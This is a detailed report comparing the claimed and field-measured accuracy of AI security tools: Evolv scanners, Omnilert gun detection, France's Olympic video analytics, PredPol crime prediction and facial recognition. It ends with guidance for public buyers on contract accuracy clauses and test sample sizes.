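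The 4.29% is the share of scans that were false alarms. At that rate, a million riders would set off about 43,000 false alarms. If each knife set off one alert, the scanners raised 130 alerts in total, and about 9% of them led to a knife.

The result for guns is harder to interpret because finding none could mean that nobody scanned had one or that the scanners missed some. The published results include no test with planted guns. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a better than even chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police also did not report how many riders refused a scan, and anyone carrying a gun had a reason to refuse.

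The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, called the trial "objectively a failure". Mayor Adams had called it "very impressive" in late August, according to ArcaMax. The trial averaged 91 scans a day across the whole system, too few to support the mayor's view or to show that the scanners miss guns. It did show that staff would deal with about ten false alarms for every knife. The police didn't report how long each scan took or how many officers each scanner needed, so nobody could check whether the scanners were faster or cheaper to run than metal detectors.

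### The regulator's case against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint on 26 November 2024, about a month after the police published those results. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the FTC accused Evolv of misrepresenting how well Express detected weapons and ignored harmless items, including in comparison with metal detectors. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first count as covering "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case without measuring how often the product fails, and this case produced no independent accuracy figure.

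Evolv settled. The FTC says the order bars the company from misrepresenting the scanner's test results, its use of AI, and its speed and labour costs compared with metal detectors. Some schools also got the right to cancel their contracts. All five commissioners voted for the action. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court decided whether the claims were false. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* said the company had lied, which the settlement does not establish.

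### Omnilert's cameras in two school districts

Omnilert sells software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for guns, so it can detect only guns visible to those cameras. The company promised to spot guns "before a shot is fired", according to Landes in *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student*.

Nashville's school district signed a two-year, $1 million contract with Omnilert in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, wounded another student and then killed himself. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reports that a district spokesman said the system had failed to detect the pistol. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras,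 while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, according to Musa's reporting for CNN.

A survivor has since sued the company. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that Omnilert, in its reply, blames the district's choice of which cameras to connect. Omnilert adds that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, "demonstrating that the system was fully functional". The alert shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun held in plain view. It doesn't show how often a connected camera will get a clear view of a gun before someone fires it, which schools need to know and which depends on the cameras as much as on the software. The district has since connected more cameras and added a second detection system.

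Baltimore County in Maryland had the opposite problem when Omnilert mistook an empty crisp packet for a gun. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, put the packet in his pocket after football practice. Minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, The Baltimore Banner reported.

The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the human check worked:

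- 7:04 pm: Omnilert raised the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: District and police safety staff looked at it and cancelled it.
- 7:17 pm: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 pm: The first patrol officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

School officials said the technology had worked as intended. This is defensible for the software and its reviewers, because the system is expected to produce some false alerts for people to reject, and the reviewers rejected this one within two minutes. But the principal still acted on the cancelled alert 11 minutes later. A false alarm rate that left out cancelled alerts would not count this case.

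Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and sent the findings to the district's superintendent, who had until 9 January to reply. The district said the findings affirmed its own internal review, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district had already announced retraining. In November 2025 a second Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, but they found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025).

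### What France asked its suppliers for

Wintics, a French video analysis company, chose not to offer gun detection for the 2024 Paris Olympics because it judged its software not good enough, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). This official committee followed France's trial of such software.

A law of May 2023 allowed police and transport operators to run the software on security cameras at large public events until 31 March 2025. The software could flag only eight kinds of event:

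- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving in the wrong direction
- intrusions into closed or sensitive areas
- people on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- dangerous crowd density
- fires

The law banned face recognition and left every decision to a person. It also required representative training data and testing in conditions similar to real use, but set no minimum detection rate.

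The French interior ministry's tender required products to detect intrusions, crowd movements and crowd density. Harder tasks, including detecting weapons and abandoned objects, were optional. The national testing laboratory ran five competing products on video that the ministry had made for the test. Technical quality counted for 60% of the final score and price for 40%. Detection performance in the laboratory made up 36.67% of the technical mark, or only about 22% of the total. Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport. Videtics supplied Cannes, the only town that took part.

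### Results by event and operator

At its largest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in about 70 places. The Paris police, the metro operator RATP and the national railway SNCF all used the same product, from Wintics, so differences between their results came from cameras, settings and surroundings. The table shows how many alerts each operator judged correct.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
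|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
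| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |

SNCF's figures imply that at most 78% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, although it says more than 80% were. In that period, 168 of its abandoned-object alerts were false, and the totals in the table imply at least 54 false intrusion alerts. SNCF also reported 100% precision for crowd density during the Games, but that was based on five alerts.

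In Cannes, Videtics' software raised 37,194 alarms from at most 17 cameras during the 2024 film festival. Staff reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer. Results improved at later events, after the town chose lower-mounted cameras, gave the supplier more time to adjust the software and raised the alert threshold. Cannes was the only place to test gun detection. At the festival, the software flagged outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose as guns, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. By the Christmas market it could detect soldiers' rifles, but it still flagged bag straps and pushchairs as weapons. Officers went to check one weapon alert there and found an unsharpened sword that was a fairground prize.

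Operators looked for missed detections only in a few spot checks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a closed area. When the committee asked, the police confirmed that no other patrols had been there. This tested detection, but on only two patrols. The committee regretted that staff had not also tested the software by leaving bags, staging intrusions and simulating fires.

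### Why some events were harder to detect

Intrusion detection is the simplest of these tasks. An operator draws a zone on the camera image, and the software has to find people and decide whether they are inside it. Most errors occur because the image is flat, so a passenger standing on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track. Shadows, reflections, branches and insects also caused false alerts, but operators could reduce these by redrawing the zone.

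To measure crowd density, the software must count the people in an area. It does this badly when cameras are too high, or so close that they cut off people's bodies. The good results for density are partly due to the high alert thresholds operators set, for example more than ten people with over five per square metre, which kept false alerts down. For crowd movements, RATP set the speed threshold so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics.

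Abandoned objects are much harder to detect because a single image can't show that an object has been abandoned. The software has to find the object, work out who owns it and detect that the owner has left. The law barred it from identifying people, so it couldn't distinguish a bag's owner from a stranger standing beside it. It also couldn't distinguish an owner who had left from one just outside the picture. The method works when the floor around the bag is empty, which is rare in a busy station.

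The software also could not reliably tell suspicious objects from ordinary station equipment. It flagged benches, bins, puddles and, more seriously, homeless people sitting still. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 of the 270 alerts (8%) useful, though a vendor could truthfully report 38% precision.

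The committee judged the detection of fires and falls the worst of all. The software mistook car headlights, shop signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook a pavement for a fallen person. Laboratory tests before the contracts could not predict many of these errors, because stations and streets looked different from the test video. Operators had also adjusted the software in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch off some cameras temporarily.

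### What France decided afterwards

Very few alerts led to action. RATP's software raised about 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 to the command post. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne. The committee attributed this partly to the exceptional number of officers on duty, who would have noticed most problems anyway. It called the software's operational value "limited but real" and left the choice between ending and extending the trial to politicians. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026), Dumortier, a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, stresses that the software contributed little to the security of the Games.

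In February 2025 a report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too patchy to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, and favoured an extension. That is a reasonable conclusion, although an extension would not by itself provide the missing data on events the system failed to detect. Parliament added an extension to a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 as unrelated to the original bill.

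The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In committee, the bill's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that there had been too little time in 2024. Socialist members said the article would prolong the trial by two years and tried to delete it, but they lost the vote on their amendment (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025, *Amendement n° CL7*). A joint committee of both houses later agreed on the article, according to the Sénat. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against algorithmic video surveillance, lists the technology among the main measures in a security law. The Constitutional Council largely upheld that law that summer.

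### Crime prediction in Plainfield

PredPol, a Californian crime prediction company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, fed police reports of past crimes into a model that each day marked small boxes on a map where it expected certain crimes. The company promised predictions free of racial bias and said that patrolling the boxes would reduce crime. A 2015 field trial in Los Angeles and Kent by George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, some of them founders of the company, supported the claim about reducing crime. They reported that the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as trained analysts did, and that patrols guided by it cut crime by an average of 7.4%.

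The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) disputed the company's promise that its software was unbiased. Reporters had found the software's predictions for 38 police forces on an unsecured server, and showed that these sent officers disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. They could not measure accuracy because, when an officer patrols a flagged area and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the criminal. The company could count both outcomes as successes.

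Data from Plainfield, New Jersey, avoid this problem because the police there had bought the software but hardly ever used it. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018 the software made 23,760 predictions, 80 a day, and officers entered only 129 of the boxes at the predicted times, by coincidence according to the department. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded those 129 and compared the remaining 23,631 with the city's crime reports. It counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the predicted shift. It also enlarged the boxes from about 500 to 600 feet a side, which favoured the company.

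| Predicted crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) found that fewer than 100 predictions across all categories were correct, a success rate below 0.5%.

That rate makes the predictions look worse than they were because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types, about one a day, compared with 80 predictions a day. Even if every crime had matched a separate prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%.

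The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation supports this for burglary. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and at any moment the burglary boxes covered at most about 4% of it. Randomly placed boxes would therefore have contained four or five of the 116 burglaries. The software's boxes contained eight, a difference that could be luck. For robberies and assaults, the boxes covered about 2% of the city. Random boxes would have contained three of these crimes, and the software's contained 20. That is much better than chance, but police already know where robberies tend to happen. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which used the software and gave it up, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar.

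Deterrence can explain little of the predictions' low success rate in Plainfield, because officers almost never followed the predictions. The analysis also doesn't show whether patrols deter crime. Officers happened to visit 44 boxes where robbery or assault was predicted, and no matching crime followed, but at a success rate of 0.6% we would expect none even if the visits had no effect.

Unreported crime matters more, because only 41% of victims of violent crime in the United States reported it to the police, according to a 2019 federal survey. If the software predicted unreported robberies and assaults equally well, counting them would raise its success rate for those crimes from 0.6% to about 1.4%. The result also covers one small city in one year, so it can't rule out better performance elsewhere.

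Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's questions and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive said the company had not bought the source code for Geolitica's prediction model.

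## Why do field results differ from claimed figures?

A field result can differ from a claimed figure because the two measure different things, because the system worked in different conditions, or because the people using it behaved differently. Different measures explain much of the gap between ShotSpotter's advertised 97% and the roughly one in ten alerts that auditors could link to a shooting. Different conditions are the most likely reason that the Essex software found 89% of people in the laboratory's test but 51% in Chelmsford. London's false alerts fell partly because the system's users, the Metropolitan Police, chose a higher threshold.

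### Changes in the measure

The same experiment can support opposite conclusions if the denominator changes. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested face search on poor pictures of computer-generated faces, which they could blur, darken or turn by exact amounts and still know who was who. In this preprint, the highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. In the journal version, *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (2026), they reported that false positives were substantially more common than misses.

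Both versions used the same recognition model, the developers' recommended threshold and a database of 167 faces. But the preprint reported false matches as a share of comparisons, while the journal article reported the share of searches that returned a stranger. Each search makes 167 comparisons, so if 0.5% of comparisons gave a false match, about 57% of searches would return at least one stranger, by the formula 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of comparisons. The researchers also changed the racial mix of their sample between versions, but that probably wasn't enough to reverse the result.

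The preprint also compared a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition with 0.1% for fingerprint examiners and 1.01% for firearm examiners. The face recognition figure came from NIST's 1:1 test, where NIST usually sets the threshold to produce exactly that rate, so it can't show that software beats a fingerprint examiner. The journal version drops the table and advises caution about such comparisons.

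Accuracy in 1:1 comparisons is also a poor predictor of which groups a search will serve badly. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) ran three published algorithms on police mugshots of about 26,000 people. In 1:1 comparisons, the algorithms were worst at separating true from false matches for white women, by a small margin, but in searches they did worst for Black women. The worst-served group changed because a 1:1 check compares each score with a fixed threshold, while a search without a threshold only has to rank the right person above everyone else.

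Even for a single algorithm and task, the miss rate depends on what the tester counts as a miss. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched a database of 12 million people using 154,549 mugshots. When the database held only each person's latest photo, NEC's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.31% of searches. The rate fell to 0.13% after they removed wrongly labelled pictures, profile views and pictures without a face. NIST (2021) later made a similar correction, removing tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts. These corrections make sense for a test of frontal portraits, but a police force's files may contain the same problems.

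The choice of measure can also change which vendor ranks first. When the database held every photo of each person, Microsoft's algorithm had fewer misses than NEC's if the right person could appear anywhere in the top 50 results, but twice as many as NEC's if only first place counted. Grother and colleagues also found that for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, although the right person often still came first. A system that returns only matches above a score threshold would probably miss most of those people, so a supplier could quote a miss rate near 0.1% for software that misses several people in 100 in a customer's live system.

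### Changes in the conditions

Poor image quality is the explanation with the best experimental evidence. Bhatta and colleagues blurred or shrank the search photo and kept the database photos sharp. One algorithm returned a stranger as the top match in more than 1% of searches for women at the heaviest blur, and in more than 10% when faces were only 28 by 28 pixels. Error rates differed much more between men and women than between Black and white people.

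As image quality fell, the highest score given to a stranger hardly changed, but the correct person's score dropped, sometimes below the stranger's. The researchers had also aligned each face for the algorithm beforehand, which a shop camera doesn't do.

Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives became less common as pictures got worse, the opposite of what Bhatta and colleagues found. Misses rose, most steeply when the resolution was reduced, and turning the face had less effect than changing blur, contrast or brightness. The studies differ in several ways, including database size, but the match threshold probably explains most of the conflict. Bhatta and colleagues used no threshold, so every search produced a name. In Cuellar's experiment, a blurred face often scored too low to match anyone. Poor pictures therefore tend to make a live system with a high threshold report nothing,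 but they give a detective using a ranked list a wrong name.

At a fixed threshold, false positives were most common when the picture was close to its original quality, so a clear picture isn't a safeguard against them. According to the preprint, this is also when an investigator has least reason to doubt the result.

Poor watchlist pictures can do more harm than poor search photos. The journal article cites work in which degrading both pictures substantially increased false identifications. This is consistent with Essex Police's explanation for its first false alert, which it blamed on a low-resolution watchlist thumbnail.

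In their experiments, Cuellar and colleagues varied one image fault at a time in synthetic faces, but a night-time doorbell picture may be dark, blurred and small all at once. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) concludes that the degradation in real surveillance footage is more complex and less predictable than in simulated images, and that current models can't handle it. The experiments therefore probably understate how much poor image quality reduces accuracy. But they used open-source algorithms, and the best commercial ones are less affected by poor pictures, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

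Small hardware can also limit accuracy, because a phone or camera may run a smaller model than the one the vendor submits to a benchmark. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) describes compact models for mobile devices. On a public test of tiny, blurred faces, the smallest model ranked the right person first 46.1% of the time, and the best larger model did so 49.6% of the time. Their top 50 candidates included the right person only 62% to 65% of the time. A bigger model helped a little, but poor pictures were the main obstacle. Load on the rest of the system can also affect field results. For example, busy airport networks have left boarding cameras unable to check passengers.

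Database size affects misses as well as false alerts. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which each tenfold increase in size lowered the chance of the right person coming first by about the same number of percentage points. Adding men to a database makes little difference to a search for a woman.

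Field systems can also run outdated software. Grother and colleagues found error rates about 100 times lower than in 2010. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the face recognition search behind Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit used two algorithms, one from about 2018 and the other from 2011. The newer one ranked his expired licence photo ninth among 243 candidates, and neither returned his current licence photo.

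### What human reviewers catch

Suppliers and police forces often respond to questions about errors by saying that a person checks every match. Several experiments have measured how well that check works. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of strangers whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted about 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at loose thresholds, and 21% of those that also occur at a strict one.

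The researchers warn that strict thresholds increase the risk where a system relies on human oversight. Reviewers are more likely to accept each remaining false match, but they accept fewer in total. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a million comparisons between strangers would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would accept nearly 90 of them. At one in 100,000, there would be ten false matches, and reviewers would accept about two.

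Reviewers also reject correct matches. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, although these were chosen as the hardest ones that the software had matched. Their errors on false matches also varied almost twofold between algorithms with similar accuracy, so a buyer's staff can make more mistakes with one product than with another that has a similar benchmark score.

Unlike these volunteers, police reviewers normally know what the algorithm decided, and this sways them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people were more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Reviewers in the field may therefore catch fewer errors than the volunteers, who caught 79% to 91%.

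Choosing from a list is harder than judging one pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces and more than 60% of the time with children's faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

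In an earlier test, passport officers compared photos with the people standing in front of them. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that the officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos and that, here too, accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training. But some officers performed very well, and Argueta and colleagues report that professional facial examiners picked the right person from lists of eight about 70% of the time. Selecting staff by testing them may therefore help more than relying on experience.

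How the screen displays candidates also affects results. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 candidates modelled on the Italian police system. When the right person was absent, participants picked someone 28% of the time if the screen showed faces in a grid, and about 40% if it showed them one at a time or in a column of four. Similarity scores had no clear effect overall, but each of the nine test conditions had only 20 people, so the study may have missed moderate effects.

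Human review gives the least protection when the picture is very small, so a poor picture can mislead both the algorithm and the person checking it. Merino and colleagues asked 100 people to compare a sharp photo with a shrunken one. Participants were right 50.7% of the time when the shrunken photo had 10 pixels between the eyes, which is no better than chance, and 35.9% of the time when it had 5. Their average confidence was still 77% at 10 pixels and 70.7% at 5. In an earlier study, forensic experts' accuracy fell from at least 94% on the best pictures to about 50% on the worst.

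A witness's identification is not an independent check on a face search either. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a face and then look for it in a set of six photos. In some sets, the person was absent and one photo was the closest lookalike that software had found in a database of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 pictures. Participants picked the lookalike 8.2%, 8.7% and 20.2% of the time, respectively. With the smallest database, they chose it about as often as each of the other five photos, but with the largest, more than twice as often. The largest database came from a different release of the photo collection, so size may not explain the whole increase. Police databases, however, can be thousands of times larger. A 2026 Indiana law forbids a line-up after a face search unless police have other evidence against the suspect.

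### Choosing the best number

Vendors decide which results to publicise. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that four companies shared first place across eight categories in a 2023 update of NIST's search test. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, highlights its results on webcam and visa photos in its own announcement. Even if each such claim is true, together they can make every vendor look better than it is.

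Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet, told police that "you will almost never get a false positive". The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, quotes the claim in *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*. Clearview admitted in a memo that bad light, poor angles and low resolution reduce accuracy. A detective in North Carolina said the software worked on good pictures, but that about 90% of his department's surveillance images weren't good enough.

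Buyers add a second selection effect by preferring the product with the highest score. Suppose ten products all have a true TPIR of 90%, and a tester tries each on 400 people who are on the list. Each score will vary by chance by about 1.5 points (one standard error), so the best score will usually be above 90% even though the products are equally accurate. The effect grows if each vendor also runs five such tests and quotes only its best score.

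| Which result the buyer sees | Average quoted TPIR | True TPIR |
|---|---|---|
| One product, one test | 90.0% | 90% |
| One product, best of five tests | 91.7% | 90% |
| Best of ten products, one test each | 92.3% | 90% |
| Best of ten products, each quoting its best of five tests | 93.4% | 90% |

In the last row, the buyer expects the system to miss 6.6% of people, but it will miss 10%, about half as many again. Nobody has lied or made a mistake. When products really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of true scores among products and e is the standard error of a test, the lead over the average product that a buyer should expect in use is roughly:

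expected lead = quoted lead × s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, half the lead disappears.

Luck matters much less in a test as large as NIST's. The lowest miss rate in the 2019 report, 0.038%, came from 58 misses, and chance would typically shift that count by about eight. But the winner's software may also happen to suit the test's pictures, and a larger test doesn't remove that advantage. Developers also received technical feedback between rounds in 2018, so they could adjust their software to the test without seeing its photographs. A product chosen for its mugshot score may therefore have a smaller lead on images from a street camera.

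### When the field beats the test

Field results can also be better than test results, as Essex Police's were for false alerts. The most common reason is that the buyer's watchlist is thousands of times shorter than NIST's largest database. Some uses have a closer benchmark, such as NIST's 2021 test of matching against the passengers expected at an airport.

Setting a higher threshold than the tester used also reduces false alerts, as in London, and easier conditions reduce misses, as at boarding gates. Police may also hold several photos of the same person, which can improve accuracy. In the 2019 test, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first 0.37% of the time when given only each person's latest photo, and 0.24% of the time when given all their photos.

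Some tests are deliberately hard. The National Physical Laboratory used a list of 180,000 faces, and Edakoth and colleagues chose the most confusing pairs they could find at each threshold. Field records can also make a system look more accurate than it is because nobody noticed or reported the errors, as with false gunshot alerts.

### Which causes a setting can correct

| Cause of the gap | What can correct it |
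|---|---|
| Errors counted per comparison instead of per search | Arithmetic, if the software compares each face separately |
| Precision quoted for a crowd with many listed people | Arithmetic, using the local base rate, which the buyer may have to estimate |
| Threshold that doesn't suit the use | A setting, which trades false alerts against misses |
| Poor photos on the watchlist | A setting that rejects them, at the cost of not looking for those people |
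| Small or blurred faces in the video | Better cameras or positions, then a new test |
| Old software | An upgrade, then a new test |
| Reviewers who accept lookalikes | A grid layout or shorter lists may help, but measuring the error rate needs planted false matches |
| A flattering winning score | A fresh test of the chosen product |

No threshold can recover a face that the camera failed to capture, or tell the right person from a stranger who scores higher.

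If testers keep their video and a record of who appeared in it, they can replay it after the threshold or algorithm changes and recalculate both error rates, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its 2022 footage. They can't use old footage to measure the effect of moving a camera or hiring new reviewers. They have to send known people past the moved camera again, and test the new reviewers on matches already known to be right or wrong.

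## How can public buyers hold vendors to their figures?

FaceFirst, an American company that sold face recognition software to police, used to advertise "an identification rate above 95%" in US government tests. But in its 2015 contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, which ran one of the country's largest police face recognition systems, FaceFirst made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product. The "Accuracy" section of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an investigation by Georgetown University's law school, quotes both statements. The 95% figure came from a 2006 test of software by Cognitec, whose algorithm FaceFirst resold, and was nine years old when the association signed the contract.

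The Perpetual Line-Up's *San Diego* (2016) found that FaceFirst repeatedly disclaimed accuracy in its contracts with the San Diego Association of Governments. As a reseller, FaceFirst has some excuse, because it didn't write the algorithm and doesn't control the customer's cameras. But the disclaimer would have left the association with little recourse if the software had found half as many people as advertised.

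Such terms are still common enough that a buyer should look for them. Clearview AI (2024) told customers in its terms of service that it "makes no guarantees as to the accuracy" of its search software, and that results are indicative, not definitive. Telling investigators that results are indicative is sound advice, but disclaiming accuracy shifts the risk of a bad product to the buyer. Under the same terms, the order form prevails if the two documents conflict, so a public body that wrote an accuracy figure into the order form would have a good argument that the figure overrode the disclaimer.

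### What a requirement has to specify

Some buyers never ask for an accuracy figure. When a bidder asked Los Angeles County what accuracy it expected from face recognition, the county replied that it had "no expectations" and wanted vendors "to enlighten us". Yet the county did set detailed accuracy requirements for fingerprint matching, according to The Perpetual Line-Up. The Perpetual Line-Up also found that four of the nine American agencies that provided contract documents had bought or upgraded their systems without any competition.

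South Sound 911, an emergency dispatch agency in Washington state, required "a match rate of a 96% confidence rating" in its 2012 tender, which mixes up an error rate with a similarity score. A vendor could meet this requirement by showing only candidates that its own software scored at 96 or above, no matter how many of them were wrong.

San Francisco's police set much stronger requirements for a face recognition system in 2009. Bidders had to reach an error rate of 1% or better and hand over all their NIST results. The winner had to pass a test on delivery and accept regular retests to detect any decline. But "error rate" could mean misses or false matches. The delivery test also only required the product to at least match its results in NIST or other independent tests, so a product could pass on clear portraits and still fail on the city's surveillance pictures.

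An enforceable requirement has seven parts, and the systems in earlier sections show what can happen when one is missing or badly written.

| Part | What the contract has to state | An example of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which error counts, as a share of what | New York's formula for gunshot detection raised the score for every false alert |
| Threshold | One setting for both error rates | A vendor can quote hits at a low threshold and false alerts at a high one |
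| Population | Who counts, including people the camera misses | The 98% match rate at US boarding gates left out the fifth of travellers whom nobody photographed |
| List size | The number of faces the system searches | Essex Police's web page combined rates for lists of 180,000 and 1,800 |
| Who measures | A tester independent of the vendor | ShotSpotter's staff decided which police complaints were real errors |
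| Sample size | The number of people and of passes | Essex Police's two-day acceptance test, with no published number of walks |
| Remedy | Repair, refund or termination | FaceFirst's disclaimer in San Diego |

The contract should specify the test conditions as well as the people to be tested. In a test at Mainz railway station in 2006 and 2007, German federal police measured facial recognition rates of 60% by day and 10–20% at night. If a contract doesn't specify the time of day, the vendor can ask for a daytime test.

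### A model clause

A clause for a live facial recognition system could read as follows. The numbers are only examples, and a buyer would choose its own.

> Using a watchlist of 2,000 faces and one threshold fixed before testing, the system shall (a) raise a correct alert on at least 80% of passes by people on the list, and (b) raise a false alert on no more than one in 10,000 passes by people not on it. A pass is any walk through the marked zone, by day or night, whether or not the camera detects a face. A tester chosen by the buyer shall measure both rates at the buyer's sites before acceptance, once a year, and after any change to the software or cameras. The system meets a limit only if the results support it with 95% confidence. If the system fails either limit, the supplier shall correct it within 60 days and pay for a new test. If it fails again, the buyer may end the contract and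 recover all fees paid since the last successful test, or since the start if there was none.

The false alert limit is one-tenth of the College of Policing's suggested ceiling. The 80% figure lies between the two true positive identification rates that testers measured for the Essex software, 51% and 89%.

A vendor will object that it can't guarantee results that depend on the buyer's cameras, lighting and watchlist photos. Omnilert made a similar argument over the Nashville shooting. The objection is fair, but the usual solution of counting only faces of good enough quality would leave out the hardest cases, as happened at the boarding gates. It is better to let the vendor inspect the site and approve the camera positions and photo standards before it signs, and then hold it accountable for results on everyone who walks through the zone.

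### How many passes a test needs

The last part of the clause to settle is what "95% confidence" requires. Suppose the true error rate is p and a tester observes n independent passes. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who sees no errors can reject p as too high. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the 3/n rule from the international standard, solved for n. Showing an error rate of at most 1% takes about 300 passes without an error, 0.1% takes 3,000, and the clause's one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

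The shortest test allows no errors, but it often fails good products. A system with half the permitted error rate would average 1.5 errors in 30,000 passes, and would make none only about 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some errors and still support the same limit on the error rate.

| False alerts allowed | Passes needed to show at most one in 10,000 | Chance that a system with half that rate passes |
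|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

A police force can get most of the passes it needs from ordinary passers-by, nearly all of whom are not on the watchlist. The cameras on Ilford High Street counted about 18,000 faces in six hours, so nine or ten such deployments would provide 169,600 passes. Officers would have to establish who set off each alert, and the contract should specify how to count people who walk away before officers identify them.

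A longer list also shortens the test. For software that compares each face separately, a list of 200,000 raises the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Testing against that limit takes 300 passes with no errors, or about 1,700 with up to ten.

Testers need volunteers to measure the true-positive identification rate (TPIR). If the system recognises them in about 416 of 500 independent passes (83%), the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%. A system with a true rate of 85% would do at least this well nearly nine times in ten. A system with a true rate of 90% would need only about 110 passes to have the same chance of showing that its rate is at least 80%.

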